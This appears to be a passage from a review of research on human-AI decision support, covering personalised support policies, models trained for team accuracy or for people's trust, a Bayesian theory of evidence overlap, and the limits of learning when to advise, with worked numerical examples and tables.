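An average for the whole staff is of little use if people need different kinds of help. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents Modiste, a tool that starts with no information about a person and learns as they work. It keeps a separate error rate for each form of support, such as no help, a model's answer, or the opinions of several other people. The more successful version finds the person's past cases that are most similar to the current one and calculates how often they were wrong with each form of support. It usually offers the form with the lowest error rate, but sometimes tries another to learn more.

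Bhatt and colleagues tested the tool on 80 online participants, who each answered 100 image questions or 60 multiple-choice questions. For the image task, the researchers distorted most of the animal pictures and made each form of support work well for different animals. The more successful version of the tool led to significantly fewer errors than every alternative, including a policy based on what suited most people in a pilot study. But each version of the image experiment had only five participants, and the researchers designed the task so that no single form of support would be best throughout.

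The multiple-choice questions covered mathematics, biology, computer science and US foreign policy, and an early OpenAI language model provided the support. Most participants generally did better with the model's help, and the personalised policy was no more accurate than always showing it. The policy did learn to withhold help from some people on mathematics, where the model was weak.

This would be harder in a hospital. The tool needs the right answer after every decision, which a radiologist may get months later or never. With so few cases, it can also detect only large differences between a radiologist's error rates with and without the model's help. If the error rate is about 20% and the tool has 50 cases of each kind, the difference has a standard error of 8 percentage points. The average effects of advice in the radiology experiment were much smaller than that.

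### Models trained for the assisted person's accuracy

The methods so far leave the model unchanged and choose when to show its output. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) instead changes the model. It assumes that a person accepts the model's answer when the model's confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise solves the case without it. The threshold follows the formula that Holstein and colleagues used for effort and pay.

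In the main experiments, a right answer adds 1 to the score, a wrong one subtracts 1, and the effort of solving a case subtracts 0.5. The person is always right when they solve a case themselves, so they should accept the model's answer only if the model is at least 75% confident. Suppose two models with calibrated confidence advise this person on 100 cases.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
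| Model's confidence | 74% on every case | 95% on 50 cases, 50% on the other 50 |
| Model's accuracy | 74% | 72.5% |
| What the person does | Solves all 100 | Accepts 50 and solves 50 |
| Total earnings | 50 | 45 + 25 = 70 |

Model B is slightly less accurate but much more useful, because the person can rely on it for half the cases. A developer who compared the two only by accuracy would choose model A. Ordinary training also optimises a model for every case, including those the person will solve alone. Bansal and colleagues therefore trained models to maximise the expected earnings of the person and model as a team, which they calculated from the probability the model gave to the true answer.

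They tested this with two types of model on two artificial data sets and four real ones, covering credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital. Expected earnings rose in 10 of the 12 combinations. But actual earnings, which count only whether each final answer was right and what it cost, fell in nine, including all eight that used real data. On the reoffending data and one of the credit data sets, both measures ended at exactly 0.5 per case, which is what the person earns by solving everything alone. Training had apparently lowered the model's confidence so far that nobody would accept its answers.

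Better models for the pair may still exist. When Bansal and colleagues simplified the data enough to search every simple model, they found some with higher actual earnings on four of the six data sets, though on two of those the gain was below 0.01 per case. They did not test this on people, and they assumed that a person is equally accurate on every case, which removes the main reason for dividing cases.

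Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, also account for trust. In their account, people keep their own answer when they are confident. When they are unsure, they accept the model's answer with a probability equal to how often the model agrees with them on the cases where they are confident. This drops the assumption of no spillover, since the model's output on one case affects what people do with its advice on another.

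For example, suppose a radiologist is right on 40% of the X-rays they are unsure about and the model is right on 80% of them. If the model agrees with 90% of the radiologist's confident readings, the radiologist follows it 90% of the time when unsure and gets 76% of those X-rays right. If it agrees with only half of the confident readings, the radiologist follows it half the time when unsure and gets 60% right. A model that specialises in what the radiologist finds hard may therefore lose the radiologist's trust and become less useful.

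Amin and colleagues train two models, one to agree with people where they are confident and one to be accurate where they are unsure. For each case, the person sees the answer of whichever model is more confident. They tested this on pictures of everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and dog breeds, which are harder to recognise. They simulated the people's responses using 4,644 answers from a pilot study. The simulated people were right 65.1% of the time without help.

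| Source of the advice | Model alone | Assisted person |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Model trained to agree with people | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Model trained for cases where people are unsure | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| One model trained for the assisted person's accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two models, with the more confident one advising | 82.6% | 75.1% |

People were most accurate when assisted by the pair of models, but the pair alone would have scored 7.5 points higher. An organisation free to assign cases should have let the pair decide every case. The comparison is somewhat artificial, because the researchers stopped training the models early, at about human accuracy, to leave room for people to contribute.

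A larger problem is that the simulated people follow exactly the trust formula the researchers designed the system for, so the simulation can't show whether real people follow it. The simulation also assumes that a model's agreement does no harm when people are confident. The trivia teams missed most possible corrections when an AI agreed with their mistake, and a radiologist might take a model's agreement as independent confirmation even though both relied on some of the same evidence. A model trained to agree would then make the radiologist surer of some wrong readings.

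### How ability and overlap decide which arrangement is best

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* analyzes how improvements in models affect people who double-count evidence they share with the model. The person and the model each estimate an unknown number using some of the clues in a common pool. The strength of the person's evidence, h, and the strength of the model's, m, are each proportional to the number of clues they have. The strength of what everyone knew beforehand is p. The *overlap*, λ, is the share of the model's clues that the person already has.

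The person in this theory knows how good the model is but treats its evidence as entirely separate from their own. The average squared errors are:

person alone: 1 / (p + h)

model alone: 1 / (p + m)

assisted person: 1 / T + 2λm / T², where T = p + h + m

The first part of the last formula is the error the person would have if there were no overlap. The second part is the error that overlap adds, through both the smaller amount of new information and the double-counting.

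In the next table, p and h are 1 and the overlap is 60%. An ideal updater, who allows for the overlap, would have the lowest error in every row.

| Strength of the model's evidence | Person alone | Assisted person | Model alone | Ideal updater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.503 | 0.769 | 0.487 |
| 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.480 | 0.556 | 0.459 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.433 | 0.400 | 0.397 |

The weak model makes the person perform slightly worse, which is impairment. The medium model produces complementarity. The strong model also helps the person, but it does better alone than the person does with its advice, so automation is the best choice. With these values, impairment ends when the model's strength reaches 0.4, and automation becomes the best choice at about 1.2.

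Overlap determines how wide the middle range is. If overlap is below one half, advice helps the person however weak the model is. At 25% overlap, complementarity lasts until the model's strength reaches about 2.6. At 75% or more, complementarity never occurs, and the hospital should use either the person or the model alone, whichever is better.

The theory predicts that overlap stays about the same as models improve, provided they draw more clues at random from the same sources. Better models would then eventually make automation the best choice in every field with some overlap, unless people learn to correct for the overlap. Giving the model a new kind of data, such as patients' records in addition to their scans, could change the overlap.

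These thresholds are not ready for hospitals to use. Nobody has tested the theory on people, and the paper that proposes it calls for studies that measure overlap in real work. The theory also assumes that people give the model's evidence its full weight, whereas the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment gave it much less. People who give the model less weight double-count less, but they also gain less from a good model. Double-counting is also only one possible mistake, and the fact-checkers' main problem was overconfidence.

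According to the theory, models should be trained to predict what people miss, because this reduces overlap. Under Amin and colleagues' trust formula, such a model could lose people's trust if it often contradicted them when they were confident. Only an experiment with people could show which effect is larger.

### Why it is harder to learn how to advise

Bordt and von Luxburg prove that learning to advise can be much harder than learning to decide, because the only data on how a person responds come from the advice they were actually given. If the person has information the model lacks, or if their interpretation of its messages is unknown, these data can't show what they would have done with different advice. The proof holds even if the person's way of responding never changes as they get used to advice.

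In the worst case, the machine has to test each candidate rule for giving advice separately. Doubling the number of rules from 1,000 to 2,000 then roughly doubles the number of cases it needs to reach the same average performance. Learning to defer avoids this because the person is fixed and the machine has only a few possible messages, one for each answer and one for "defer". The machine can therefore use each result to work out how well many of the rules would have done. By Bordt and von Luxburg's formula, the same doubling requires only about 10% more cases.

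If a rule set beforehand divides the cases, the radiologist and the model can both keep learning, because how one decides doesn't affect the other's results. This fails if the hospital is learning the rule at the same time. The researchers believe the problem is about as hard as the worst case when a person receives yes-or-no recommendations and is learning when to overrule them, but they have not proved it.

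Real problems may be easier than the worst case. Bhatt and colleagues' tool can learn something from 60 or 100 decisions because it chooses among only two or three forms of support and assumes that similar cases have similar error rates. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that developers often build a few candidate systems from old data and test which one works best with people. Their results suggest that developers can't do much better than this without further assumptions about the problem.

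### What each method assumes and costs

| Method | Assumptions it drops | Data it needs | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective disclosure (*Should I stay or should I show?*) | No influence, binding assignment | Answers to each case with and without the output, from different people | 545 people |
| Personalised support (Bhatt and colleagues) | No influence, binding assignment, and the need for past answers | The right answer straight after each decision | 80 people, and simulations |
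| Training for the pair's earnings (Bansal and colleagues) | Binding assignment, and no influence on whether the person accepts the answer | The person's average accuracy and the costs of effort and mistakes | Calculations only |
| Two models for trust and accuracy (Amin and colleagues) | No influence, no spillover, binding assignment | People's answers and confidence on a sample of cases | Simulated people |
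| Theory of overlap (*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*) | No influence, binding assignment | A measure of how much evidence the person and the model share | Mathematics only |
| Bandit analysis (Bordt and von Luxburg) | No influence, binding assignment, and in its general form no spillover and stable answers | The result of every decision | Mathematics only |

Each method keeps the assumptions that the table doesn't list. All of them keep the fixed-cost assumption, so they too don't account for contributions such as a bail judge's order for drug treatment.

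Most of them also assume some version of stable answers, although staff may change how they use a model over months of work. A hospital could check for such changes by continuing to show or hide the output at random on a small share of X-rays. If it did so on 2% of 50,000 X-rays a year, it would have about 500 readings with the output and 500 without. At an error rate of about 20%, the standard error of the difference between the two groups would be 2.5 percentage points, so the hospital would notice a large change within a year but could easily miss a small one.
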